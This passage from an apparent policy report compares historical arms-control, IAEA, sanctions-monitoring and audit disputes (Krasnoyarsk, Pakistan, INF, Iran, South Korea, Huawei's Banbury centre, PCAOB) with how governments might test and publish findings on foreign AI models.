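Six years passed between detection and confession, and publicity may have lengthened the delay. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that public accusations of cheating left the commission less room to settle disputes. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said that the radar had become a matter of "face", with Washington determined to extract an admission that Moscow was determined not to give. By 1988 American officials were looking for ways to make it easier for Moscow to back down. A memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, published by the Office of the Historian, listed options such as dismantling the radar and perhaps building a space facility on the site.

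But Starodubov had rejected the private request too, and a secret complaint would have put less pressure on Moscow. The change of Soviet leadership probably mattered more than either approach. Shevardnadze presented his admission as proof that the Soviet Union now acknowledged and corrected its foreign policy mistakes.

Accusing Moscow was also awkward for the Reagan administration because it did so little about the violations it alleged. By early 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times, the administration had charged the Soviets with 14 certain, probable, possible or questionable violations and had taken no action on them. Its own arms control director said that none had yet harmed American security. Conservatives asked why the government was negotiating new agreements with a state it called a cheat.

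The evidence explains the timing better in this case than in the other three. Washington couldn't have complained before it saw the radar, and it complained within months. The evidence explains the choice of words less well. Britain did not dispute the facts, yet according to Hansard (1986), the record of the British Parliament, ministers would say only that the radar gave rise to "serious questions" when they discussed it in March 1986. They added that Britain was not a party to the treaty.

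### Certifying that Pakistan had no bomb

The United States kept its complaints about Pakistan, a friendly country, private for as long as it could. In July 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, on a secret visit to confront Pakistan's ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, about clandestine purchases of nuclear technology. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* explains that publicity could have put Pakistan's American aid at risk, at a time when Washington needed the country's help to arm the Afghans fighting the Soviet army. Zia denied everything. Walters reported that Zia was either ignorant or "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met", according to documents described in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

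Congress tried to make the president address the issue openly. Under the Pressler amendment, which Reagan signed in August 1985, Pakistan could receive aid and military equipment only if the president certified in writing each year that it did not "possess a nuclear explosive device" and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. The Dawn essay *The correct narrative on Pressler* calls the first certification factual and the second a matter of judgement, and argues that the amendment favoured continued aid.

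Most of the freedom came from the word "possess". If a country enriched uranium, bought components and designed a weapon, a lawyer could still say that it possessed no device until somebody assembled one. The certificate could therefore be literally true and still mislead anyone who took it as reassurance about the programme.

Some officials thought the government was being too lenient. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in July 1987 that Pakistan was already violating an American "red line" on enriching uranium, according to a document list from the University of Maryland. He wanted to cut off aid under a separate law, the Solarz amendment, which penalised countries for smuggling nuclear goods out of the United States. In November Shultz recommended that Reagan certify, according to the archive's summary of *Certification on Pakistan* (Adelman,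 1987). Reagan eventually invoked the Solarz amendment, the only time a president has done so, but immediately waived its penalty on national security grounds, according to Dawn.

In 1990 President George H. W. Bush could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered stayed undelivered (Congressional Record, 1995). The usual explanation for the change is that Washington needed Pakistan less after the Soviet army left Afghanistan in February 1989. Carnegie and Carson likewise treat Pakistan's programme as one that Washington hid until 1990.

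The rival explanation is that Pakistan went from having components to having a device at about that time, and that Bush then reported what his analysts told him. The dates partly support this, since Bush certified once more in 1989, after the Soviet withdrawal. If the war had been the only reason to certify, he could have stopped then. But officials had known for years that Pakistan was moving towards a weapon, and they kept issuing certificates that left out how close it was. The delay gave Pakistan several more years of American aid while its programme advanced, and Pakistan tested a bomb in 1998.

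### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to American officials quoted in a New York Times article on the Atlantic Council's website, Russia began testing a new cruise missile as early as 2008, and by the end of 2011 the Obama administration had decided that the missile raised a compliance concern. Briefings to Congress began in late 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate* (2014). American diplomats first raised the issue with Russia in May 2013. They also informed NATO allies, which the press reported in January 2014.

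The State Department's annual report, which was to contain the public finding, had been late since April, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S. Concludes Russia Violated INF Treaty* (2014). Secretary of State John Kerry spoke to Russia's foreign minister on 27 July, President Barack Obama wrote to Vladimir Putin on 28 July, and the State Department published the report on 29 July. The report declared Russia in violation of the INF Treaty but did not name the missile or cite any evidence.

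The United States took another four years to release the details. In 2016 it said that the weapon met the treaty's definition of a banned cruise missile, and it called a meeting of the treaty's confidential body, the Special Verification Commission. It released the missile's Russian designation, 9M729, in late 2017 and more about the violation in late 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. By then Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

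Officials presumably withheld the details to protect their sources, the same disclosure dilemma as with the Cuban photographs of 1962. In the meantime, Russia could deny the charge without explaining any particular test. ExchangeMonitor reported that Russia also responded with accusations about the target missiles America uses to test its defences.

The Washington Free Beacon's *Russia Violates Intermediate Nuclear Missile Treaty* charged that the administration had kept the breach secret since 2010, and reported that Mike Rogers, a Republican subcommittee chairman in the House, had criticised it for delaying the report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* offers a more innocent explanation, that analysts may have disagreed for years about what the missile could do, or that early flights may have stayed under 500 kilometres, with the first longer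 one in 2012 or 2013. This is believable because a satellite photograph of a cruise missile can't show its range.

It would explain why nobody declared a violation before 2013, but not why the public heard nothing of a concern that Congress already knew about. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says* notes that the administration had recorded the concern in earlier, classified versions of the compliance report. Diplomacy probably explains that silence and some of the delay between April and July 2014. The publicity in 2014 didn't stop the missile, and nobody knows whether earlier publicity would have.

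### What a duty to report changed

The reporting laws did force presidents to write something each year, and occasionally the findings favoured Moscow. In February 1985 Reagan announced that the Soviet Union was complying with rules on dismantled missile sites and submarines. A government that could choose what to report would have had little reason to publish that about a rival.

Officials came to exercise much of their discretion through wording. In January 1984 Reagan's officials called some Soviet actions violations and others "probable" or "likely" ones. They called Soviet nuclear tests a "likely violation" of the agreed 150-kiloton limit, though they wrote that the evidence was ambiguous and that they could not reach a definitive conclusion. Officials could also put what they didn't want to publish in the classified version. In his 1985 message, Reagan acknowledged that further compliance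 issues would "not be publicly disclosed at this time".

The Pressler amendment did not allow gradations like these. Congress wrote the certification, and the president had to sign it or the aid would end. Presidents therefore had a strong reason to read "possess" as narrowly as they could. Under the Solarz amendment, Reagan could find that Pakistan had broken the rules and still continue the aid, and he did. Two laws about one country can't establish a rule, but they suggest that officials admit an awkward fact more readily when doing so doesn't trigger a penalty they badly want to avoid.

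### Where the comparison with AI fails

The yellow rain case is the closest parallel to AI testing. Independent specialists could discredit the charge because Meselson obtained samples for them from ABC News and from Canadian and Australian officials. Many people had handled those samples, and each side could blame the other's results on contamination or decay. Open-weight models avoid most of this problem because every laboratory that downloads the same weights has an identical sample that doesn't decay.

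The comparison is much weaker for deciding what a finding means. Treaties set out in advance what counts as a breach, such as a range above 500 kilometres, an explosion above 150 kilotons, or an early-warning radar in the interior. Katayev could compare the Krasnoyarsk radar with the text of the ABM Treaty, in which the Soviet Union had promised to keep such radars on its borders, and conclude that his own government was in the wrong. There is no agreed standard for when an AI model is unsafe. CAISI could measure how well GLM-5.3 hacks, but no rule set a limit on that skill, so any verdict beyond the measurement was the US government's own. Z.ai had also made no promise to Washington that its model would stay below some level of skill.

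## International inspectors under political pressure, 2003 to 2024

In all four of those disputes, the accuser was a government with its own interests at stake. Carnegie and Carson would give the evidence to an international body instead, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). At one meeting in November 2004, the IAEA's governing board had to judge reports on South Korea, an American ally, and Iran, a rival that the United States accused of seeking a nuclear bomb. Both countries had enriched uranium and produced plutonium without telling the agency.

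A country's safeguards agreement with the IAEA requires it to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check it. The inspectors belong to a technical secretariat, which establishes what the country did. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, decides whether that amounts to non-compliance with the agreement. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Non-compliance has no agreed definition, but Carlson, in *Defining Noncompliance*, counted five countries that the Board had found non-compliant.

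### South Korea and Iran

South Korea disclosed its uranium experiments in August 2004, six months after it accepted a stricter set of inspection rules called the Additional Protocol. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), scientists at a state institute had used lasers in 2000 to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. Other scientists had separated plutonium in an experiment in 1982. The government said it had not known about either experiment.

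The inspectors had suspected the plutonium work since 1997, when they found traces of it in samples from a Seoul reactor site. South Korea did not admit to it when asked in 1999, and acknowledged it only in March 2004. It also refused them visits to its laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. A diplomatic source told the Arms Control Association's magazine that senior officials had probably known about the laser experiments, which involved 14 government scientists and expensive equipment.

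Iran had been hiding a much bigger programme. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) traces it to 1985 and describes how Iran bought drawings from a clandestine network for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Inspectors began asking questions in August 2002. Between February and October 2003, Iran dismantled equipment, renovated a workshop to hide what had happened there and submitted false declarations.

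| | South Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched by laser | 200 milligrams, 10.2% uranium-235 on average and up to 77% | Milligrams, at most 8% on average and up to 13% |
| Plutonium produced | About 0.7 grams | About 0.1 grams |
| Largest enrichment project | Laboratory experiments, since dismantled | A plant under construction for over 50,000 centrifuges |
| Response to inspectors | Denials and refused visits, then active cooperation from August 2004 | Extensive concealment until October 2003, then better but incomplete cooperation |

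South Korea had made more plutonium and enriched uranium to a much higher level. None of these amounts was nearly enough for a weapon, so the centrifuge plant mattered more than the small quantities of material produced.

On 26 November 2004 the IAEA Board closed its discussion of South Korea with a statement by its chair. The chair called the failure to report the experiments "of serious concern", but added that the quantities were not significant and that the Board welcomed Seoul's cooperation (IAEA, 2004). The Board passed no resolution and did not refer the case to the Security Council.

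The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Says Iran Deal Is Not Reassuring* reported that Iran also avoided referral that month because Britain, France and Germany had persuaded it to suspend enrichment work. In August 2005, Iran restarted a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment. On 24 September, the Board found Iran non-compliant by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, but did not decide when to report this to the Security Council. The leaked vote list in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards* (2005) shows that Venezuela voted against and that Russia and China abstained.

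On 4 February 2006 the Board voted by 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Russia and China voted in favour this time. According to Kerr's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, the Western powers had agreed that the Council would not act until after the Board's March meeting. South Korea voted against Iran both times.

### Was it the alliance or the conduct?

American diplomats made it easy for critics to accuse the United States of favoring its allies. At the November 2004 meeting, the US delegate applauded Seoul's corrective actions while Washington was trying to bring Iran before the Security Council. "Allies of the U.S. can do what they want," a diplomat from a non-aligned country told Reuters, in a story China Daily carried as *South Korea appeals to IAEA over nuclear experiments* (2004).

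Washington had competing interests, though. Wolfsthal (2004), in *Seoul Should Not Fear the United Nations Security Council*, wrote that John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, wanted the Board to refer South Korea because this would make it easier to refer Iran. South Korea's vice foreign minister said that 21 countries spoke in the closed meeting and none favoured referral. If that is accurate, the reluctance extended well beyond Washington.

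Politics also delayed the finding against Iran. Carlson, who headed Australia's safeguards office, considered it clear by 2003 that Iran was non-compliant. He wrote that governments held back because they feared Iran would stop cooperating or leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and because they doubted that the Security Council could agree on a response. In September 2005 the Board condemned breaches that the director general had already described in November 2003. The Board's discretion benefited a rival of the United States for nearly two years because several governments wanted a negotiated settlement.

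Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, argued in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) that South Korea had plainly been non-compliant and that political considerations played "a dominant role" in the Board's decision not to refer the case. Seoul was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and a referral would have embarrassed it. Goldschmidt accepted that Iran's violations were much more severe and that nothing pointed to military involvement in South Korea.

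Carlson rejected this approach as too rigid. He argued that the agency's statute requires the Board to use its judgement, and that judgement need not be political. He compared South Korea and Egypt, which the Board had not found non-compliant, with the five countries that it had. All seven had produced some fissile material in secret, so secret production alone couldn't explain the different outcomes. But the five had, or were suspected of having, a weapons purpose, and they meant to produce more. He found neither in South Korea or Egypt. He also recorded no obstruction by South Korea, which is generous given the denial in 1999 and the two refused visits.

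Libya's case helps separate the two explanations. Libya was not a US ally and admitted to a secret weapons programme, but then cooperated fully. In March 2004 the Board found it non-compliant and reported it "for information purposes only" to the Security Council, which welcomed its cooperation. Even an unfriendly state could therefore avoid punishment by being open, which supports Carlson's emphasis on conduct.

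The same precedent makes the treatment of South Korea harder to defend. Eight months earlier the Board had recorded a violation without punishing anyone, and Wolfsthal urged it to do something similar for Seoul. The differences in scale and cooperation are good reasons for not imposing sanctions on South Korea, but weaker reasons for avoiding the word "non-compliance". Politics probably decided that choice of wording. By 2010 Goldschmidt had softened his position. In *Safeguards Noncompliance*, he accepted that South Korea's case had needed no action by the Security Council, but thought the Board should at least have passed a resolution expressing concern.

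### A finding left in a restricted report

The Board was even more lenient with Egypt, which had failed to declare imported uranium compounds, fuel rods and experiments in three laboratories. In February 2005 the Board received a report on these failures but passed no resolution. It did not ask for the report to be made public, although it had done so for the report on South Korea. The agency then stopped mentioning the matter in its annual reports.

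Inspectors later found more undeclared material in Egypt and, in 2007 and 2008, particles of highly enriched uranium whose source they couldn't identify. Goldschmidt (2009), in *The IAEA Reports on Egypt*, complained that the secretariat told the Board about the particles only in its safeguards report for 2008, which goes to member states but not the public. That report concluded that all of Egypt's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Goldschmidt called this "correct but misleading", since the worrying material was what Egypt had not declared. He saw no evidence that Egypt was deliberately evading its obligations, but he criticized the agency's reluctance to report promptly and explicitly.

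This weakened one of his proposals. A few months earlier he had suggested that the Board treat any special report on a country as a report of non-compliance unless the report stated otherwise. He foresaw the objection that officials would then put awkward findings in the restricted annual report, but he dismissed it because a cover-up would ruin the agency's credibility if discovered. Officials had used the annual report in much this way for Egypt without any such rule, and an automatic penalty like the Pressler amendment's would have given them another reason to do so.

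The inconsistencies also let Iran argue that its referral had no legal basis, because the inspectors had never concluded that it was non-compliant. Goldschmidt thought this was wrong in law, but blamed the agency for describing similar failures in different words. The day after the referral vote in February 2006, Iran stopped observing the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but not ratified, and the IAEA had to remove cameras and seals that the basic agreement didn't require. After publishing an adverse finding, the inspectors had thus lost some of the access they needed to make further findings.

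### The end of the North Korea panel

The Security Council set up a panel of experts in 2009 to monitor its sanctions on North Korea. The UN secretary-general appointed the experts, who numbered eight in the panel's later years and included nationals of the United States, China and Russia. They never had free access to North Korea. They worked from satellite images, shipping records, seized goods and answers from governments and companies, and they published much of this evidence in long annexes.

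Council members interfered with the panel's reports long before one of them closed the panel. In 2011 China blocked publication of a report that described suspected missile trade between North Korea and Iran, although the text leaked. In 2018 the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, accused Russia of pressing the experts to remove references to violations by Russians from a report, and Washington then held up the revised version because of the changes.

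After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea began to examine North Korean arms shipments to Russia. Russia had voted for the Security Council resolutions that banned this trade. The panel's report of March 2024 described voyages by Russian ships between the North Korean port of Rajin and ports in Russia's far east. On 28 March, thirteen Security Council members voted to renew the panel's mandate and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal, and the mandate expired on 30 April.

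Russia gave other reasons for its veto. Its ambassador said that the panel had come to repeat biased Western information, and Russia wanted the Council to put a time limit on the sanctions themselves. Moscow had complained about the sanctions for years, so it hadn't simply invented its objections to justify the veto. But the timing makes self-protection the more likely motive, because Russia had let the panel continue each year until the experts were investigating Russia's own arms supply. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to smashing a security camera to avoid being caught.

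In October 2024 eleven countries announced a replacement for the panel, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Russia can't veto its work. Its first report, in May 2025, was blunter than the panel's reports. The team said North Korea had sent Russia up to nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition in 2024, along with at least 100 ballistic missiles.

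The new group has no mandate from the Security Council. The Council's resolutions had urged every UN member to supply the old panel with information, so a shipping registry or bank in a neutral country had reason to answer its letters. It has no comparable reason to answer eleven governments, all allies or close partners of the United States. The old panel's findings also carried weight because Chinese and Russian experts had helped write them. Russia can now dismiss the new group's findings as the work of its opponents, however good the evidence is, much as China could dismiss a verdict from the Network of AI institutes.

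### How China kept its place in *Doing Business*

Officials in Vienna and New York argued over findings that were already in writing, whereas World Bank staff changed a finding before anyone outside the bank could see it.

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments cared about the ranking, and Chinese officials had complained that China's place did not reflect its reforms. China fell from 78th place to 85th in a draft of the 2018 edition, but was 78th again when the Bank published the report in October 2017.

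In September 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate, reported to the Bank's board that aides to its president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressed staff to look for changes of method that would help China, such as including data from Hong Kong. It also found that Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, and an adviser, Simeon Djankov, had later pressed for changes to particular data points. Staff altered China's answers on starting a business, legal rights in lending and paying taxes, which raised its ranking by seven places. The Bank was then asking its member governments for more capital and needed China's support.

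Georgieva had become head of the International Monetary Fund by the time the report appeared. She rejected its account of her role and said she had only asked staff to check their figures. Shanta Devarajan, who had overseen the *Doing Business* team, backed her, saying he had never felt pressure to change the data. The Fund's board reviewed the matter in October 2021, found that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly, and kept her in her post.

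The dispute was about who caused the change in China's ranking. The ranking itself was less disputed, because an internal review had concluded in December 2020 that China belonged in 85th place. The Bank abandoned *Doing Business* on the day it released WilmerHale's findings. Readers of the 2018 edition had little reason to question the ranking because China appeared to have held steady at 78th, whereas they might have noticed if the report had been withheld.

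### What protects a finding

The staff who collected data for *Doing Business* worked under managers who were also raising money from the governments they ranked. IAEA inspectors have more distance from the governments they inspect, since they report to a director general and leave the verdict to the Board. Politics can still influence that verdict, but readers can see where it might have done so. They can compare the secretariat's account of the South Korean experiments with the Board's mild conclusion and decide whether the conclusion follows. An AI institute could copy this arrangement by letting its testers publish measurements and leaving a minister to interpret them.

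Separating inspectors from the political body they report to is of little use if that body also controls publication. The IAEA Board released the report on South Korea but not the one on Egypt, which stayed restricted. The North Korea panel was weaker still, because a single government could hold up a report and a single permanent member of the Security Council could block the panel's renewal. A fixed publication date and a mandate that continues unless a majority ends it would have removed both weaknesses. But powerful states may refuse to create a body on those terms. The eleven-country team gave up universal membership to escape the veto.

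A finding can be corrected later if the evidence has been kept. The World Bank could restore China's ranking because the earlier figures still existed. In South Korea, inspectors sealed the dismantled laser equipment and the solution left from the plutonium experiment so that they could test them again. After Iran renovated its workshop, however, inspectors could no longer take samples with the centrifuge equipment in place. The equivalent evidence for a test of an AI model would be a dated copy of the prompts, answers and scores, stored before any official outside the testing team sees the result.

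The IAEA also lets the accused state respond, though mostly in separate documents. Iran sent comments on a report in March 2004, and after the 2005 resolution the agency circulated a letter from Iran to all members at Iran's request (IAEA 2005). A reader who has only the original report won't see such replies. The inspectors partly made up for this by including Iran's explanations in the report itself, next to their own assessments. For example, when Iran blamed uranium contamination at a Tehran reactor on leaking gas bottles, the inspectors recorded the explanation, noted that Iran had changed its account of which bottles had leaked, and wrote that they did not find the explanation technically plausible.

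## Audits exposed to sanctions and retaliation, 2010 to 2025

The closest precedent for a government testing a foreign power's software is an arrangement in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where the Chinese company Huawei paid vetted specialists to search its telecoms equipment for flaws on Britain's behalf. Unlike the states that the IAEA inspects, Huawei had signed no treaty, and it agreed because it wanted to keep selling to British phone companies.

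### How the Huawei centre worked

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in November 2010, about five years after BT, Britain's largest telephone company, gave Huawei a major contract. It had around 40 staff by 2019. They held the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, but Huawei employed them. The intelligence agency GCHQ, and later its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had the final say on which products they examined.

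In June 2013 Parliament's intelligence committee credited the government with using Huawei's worries about its reputation to make the company pay for the centre, but asked why the centre was only then approaching full operation, according to the UK Government's reply (2013). The committee feared that Huawei was "effectively policing themselves" and wanted GCHQ to take over, as ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BT's Chinese Kit* (2013) reported.

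Kim Darroch, the prime minister's national security adviser, reviewed the centre that December and kept its staff employed by Huawei. His reasons, given in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), were mostly practical. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, so outsiders would have had trouble getting complete access to its code and engineers. He instead recommended an oversight board, chaired by a senior GCHQ official with Huawei as deputy chair, and a yearly audit of the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

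From 2012 the centre sent each finding to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. It could delay giving Huawei the full details of a nationally significant flaw while British operators protected their networks, and it did so in 2019. The auditors, Ernst & Young, found that three reports on minor flaws had reached Huawei before the British side that year. The centre then changed its software so that nobody could generate Huawei's report before the British one.

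### What "limited assurance" meant

In its *1st Annual Report* (2015), the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated". By July 2018, the board could offer only "limited assurance" of this, according to its *Annual Report 2018*.

The main reason was that the centre had trouble matching the code it reviewed to the products in use. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into a binary, which the equipment runs. The centre's analysts in Banbury studied source code, so their findings were useful to a phone company only if the same code had produced the binary in its network. Huawei could not reliably build the same binary twice. Its engineers and the centre's staff tried to fix this for four products and at first succeeded with one.

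| Report | Year examined | Products evaluated | Board's view of Huawei's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2017 | 27 | New shortcomings in engineering |
| 2019 | 2018 | 39 | No material progress |
| 2020 | 2019 | 42 | Limited progress |
| 2021 | 2020 | 24 | Known flaws fixed, but no overall improvement in quality |

The flaws were often basic. In the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the NCSC listed default passwords, weak cryptography and memory errors in parts of the software that anyone on a public network could reach. Four British operators ran five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. When Huawei repaired a set of critical flaws in its broadband equipment, it introduced another major one.

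The board's judgement of "limited assurance" concerned only whether Britain could manage the long-term risk. The board added that the networks were no more vulnerable than the year before. Finding so many flaws helped a little, because the operators then knew what to protect.

The NCSC did not believe that the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. That was a fair reading of the evidence, but testing could never have settled the matter. An unprotected memory buffer looks the same whether a programmer was careless or an intelligence service asked for it. In 2013 Darroch had written, more cautiously, that the flaws found up to then "could be explained" as genuine errors. An AI tester who finds that a model writes insecure code can likewise report the behaviour with much more confidence than the motive behind it.

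Attributing the defects to poor engineering also made the reports easier to publish. Huawei had three executives on the board, including the deputy chair, yet the members unanimously agreed to the 2018, 2019 and 2020 reports, none of which had a confidential annex. Under the board's rules, GCHQ could overrule a dissenting member, so Huawei could not have blocked a report. But it might have objected publicly to an accusation of sabotage. Agreeing to a list of engineering faults let it promise repairs and keep its customers.

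Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) described Britain's March 2019 report as the most detailed public criticism of Huawei's security by any national government up to then, so Britain was not protecting the company. The report came out while the United States was pressing its allies to exclude Huawei and before British ministers had settled their policy. The fixed annual schedule probably helped get it published, because an official who wanted to hold back bad news would have had to explain a missing report.

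### Why Britain banned Huawei in 2020

In January 2020, after two reports that gave only limited assurance, ministers decided that Huawei could stay in the 5G network, but barred it from the sensitive core and capped its share of the rest at 35%. On 14 July they reversed the decision, banned phone companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove what they already had by the end of 2027.

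The test results stayed the same over those six months while American sanctions changed. In May 2019 the United States had put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Huawei coped by using its stockpiles and designing replacement parts. A year later the Commerce Department extended its controls to certain goods made abroad with American chip technology. Covington's *Commerce Department Amends Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule, Further Restricting Transfers to Huawei* (2020) explains that the new rule covered transfers within a foreign country as well as shipments across borders.

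The rule was meant to weaken Huawei, but it also disabled the British centre in Banbury that checked the company. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was also on the Entity List. According to the NCSC, Huawei could no longer send it affected equipment, designs or binaries. The 2019 listing had already made it harder for the centre to buy testing tools, though it still completed that year's programme.

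The NCSC also worried about Huawei's future products. Without American design tools, the company would have to refit its products with chips they had not been designed for or create new design tools, which the NCSC called "a truly Herculean task". Either way, quality would probably fall, and the centre would have more to check with the same staff.

Politics may have helped ministers accept this advice. In March, 38 Conservative MPs had voted against their own government over Huawei, and the US government had pressed for a ban throughout. But officials did not invent the sanctions argument in July. They had already warned in January that further sanctions could change their assessment, according to the UK Government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020). CFR, an American think tank, also listed the sanctions first when explaining the U-turn. The UK Government's *Huawei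 Draft Designation Notice*, a legal document for enforcing the ban, still cites the 2018, 2019 and 2020 engineering reports and says that the sanctions worsened the problems they describe.

A Chinese spokeswoman responded to Britain's ban on Huawei by accusing the country of politicising trade and promising "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies (WorldECR, 2020). The ban threatened far more of Huawei's revenue than the critical reports published in the years before it.

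On 1 November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still owned indirectly but which was not on the Entity List. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) calls this the only way to keep the centre running. The same year, a contractual matter limited which products the NCSC could choose for the centre to analyse, and the board warned that no contract should do so. Testers who depend on the company they are testing can lose access through its contracts as well as through sanctions.

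### American inspectors and Chinese audits

The United States found a way to publish bad results about Chinese firms without losing access to them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. For years China refused to let it properly inspect auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, so American investors had to trust audits that no American regulator could check.

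Congress responded in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If China obstructed the inspectors for three years in a row, American exchanges would have to stop trading the shares of companies that used the uninspected accountants. Congress later cut the period to two years. Rappler (2023) reported that roughly 200 Chinese companies were at risk.

Beijing signed an access agreement in August 2022. The American side had three conditions: it alone would choose which audits to examine, it would see complete working papers, and it could question anyone involved. The PCAOB then sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks. The PCAOB (2022) reports that they deliberately chose some audits of the kind China had withheld before, including those of large state-owned companies. In December the PCAOB declared that it had complete access, which removed the immediate threat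 of delisting.

The PCAOB (2023) published critical inspection findings in May 2023, after its access was secure. Its inspectors had reviewed eight audits, four by KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and four by PwC in Hong Kong. In all four KPMG audits and three of the PwC audits, they found that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their work on the accounts or on the company's financial controls. The sample was small and selected partly for risk, so it cannot show how common the problem was among Chinese auditors. The PCAOB said the failures resembled those it usually finds on its first visit to a country.

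PwC said it was working with the regulator on the problems, and KPMG said it had taken steps to address them. Neither firm lost the right to audit American-listed companies because of the reports. That November the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four people a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. China still did not end the inspections. In December 2025, the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no finding of obstruction in force.

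The law explains much of this restraint. It threatened to delist Chinese companies if China blocked inspections, but not if inspectors found problems. Beijing therefore had more to lose by blocking inspectors than by letting them publish. Iran faced the opposite incentive in 2006, when it cut back the IAEA's access the day after the agency's Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council.

The law also limits what the public learns. Reports name the accounting firm but not the companies whose audits failed. The PCAOB keeps weaknesses in a firm's internal quality controls secret for a year, then publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed them to the board's satisfaction. The same rule applies to American firms, so a Chinese firm can't easily claim that the delay or the publication singles it out.

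Washington was scrutinising the agreement again in October 2026, when the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). He watched inspections in Shanghai and met China's chief securities regulator in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that the American side insisted it had not lowered its standards.

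An AI institute could adopt the uniform rules, but it would have trouble finding an equivalent threat. Z.ai's shares trade in Hong Kong, so Washington cannot threaten to expel it from an American exchange. The company is already on the Entity List, so Washington also has fewer export restrictions left to threaten it with.

### Reprisals against private investigators

Private firms that investigate Chinese companies have no government agreement to protect them. On 20 March 2023, police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that runs background checks on companies and their suppliers. They detained all five Chinese employees there and closed the office. Beijing's statistics bureau later fined Mintz about $1.5 million for carrying out 37 investigations without the permit required for foreign-linked surveys. Mintz said in March 2025 that the last of the detained staff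 had been released.

Press reports connected the raid to the firm's work on forced labour in Xinjiang, the western region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Chinese officials never gave that as the reason, and the fine concerned permits. This uncertainty can deter more work than a clear ban would, because nobody outside the police knows which job led to the raid.

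In September 2020, five organisations that inspect factories, including France's Bureau Veritas and Germany's TÜV SÜD, said they would no longer do labour audits in Xinjiang. The US government had warned two months earlier that the authorities had reportedly detained and threatened auditors, and that workers could not speak freely. Under those conditions, a clean audit could mean either that a factory had no violations or that workers and auditors were too afraid to report them.

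Congress responded to the missing audits with a law, in force since June 2022, under which American customs officers presume that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. This resembles Milgrom's solution, in which buyers assume that a seller who discloses nothing has a bad product. The presumption is harsh on an honest factory whose government won't allow a credible inspection.

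Volkswagen commissioned an audit in response to suspicions of forced labour at its joint-venture plant in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. In December 2023 the German consultancy Löning announced that it had found no sign of forced labour there. A Chinese law firm had done the work on site. Löning's staff publicly distanced themselves from the project, and in 2024 journalists who obtained the confidential report found that the interviews had been streamed to the law firm's head office. The finding may have been correct, but workers had little reason to report forced labour on camera. Volkswagen announced the sale of the plant in November 2024.

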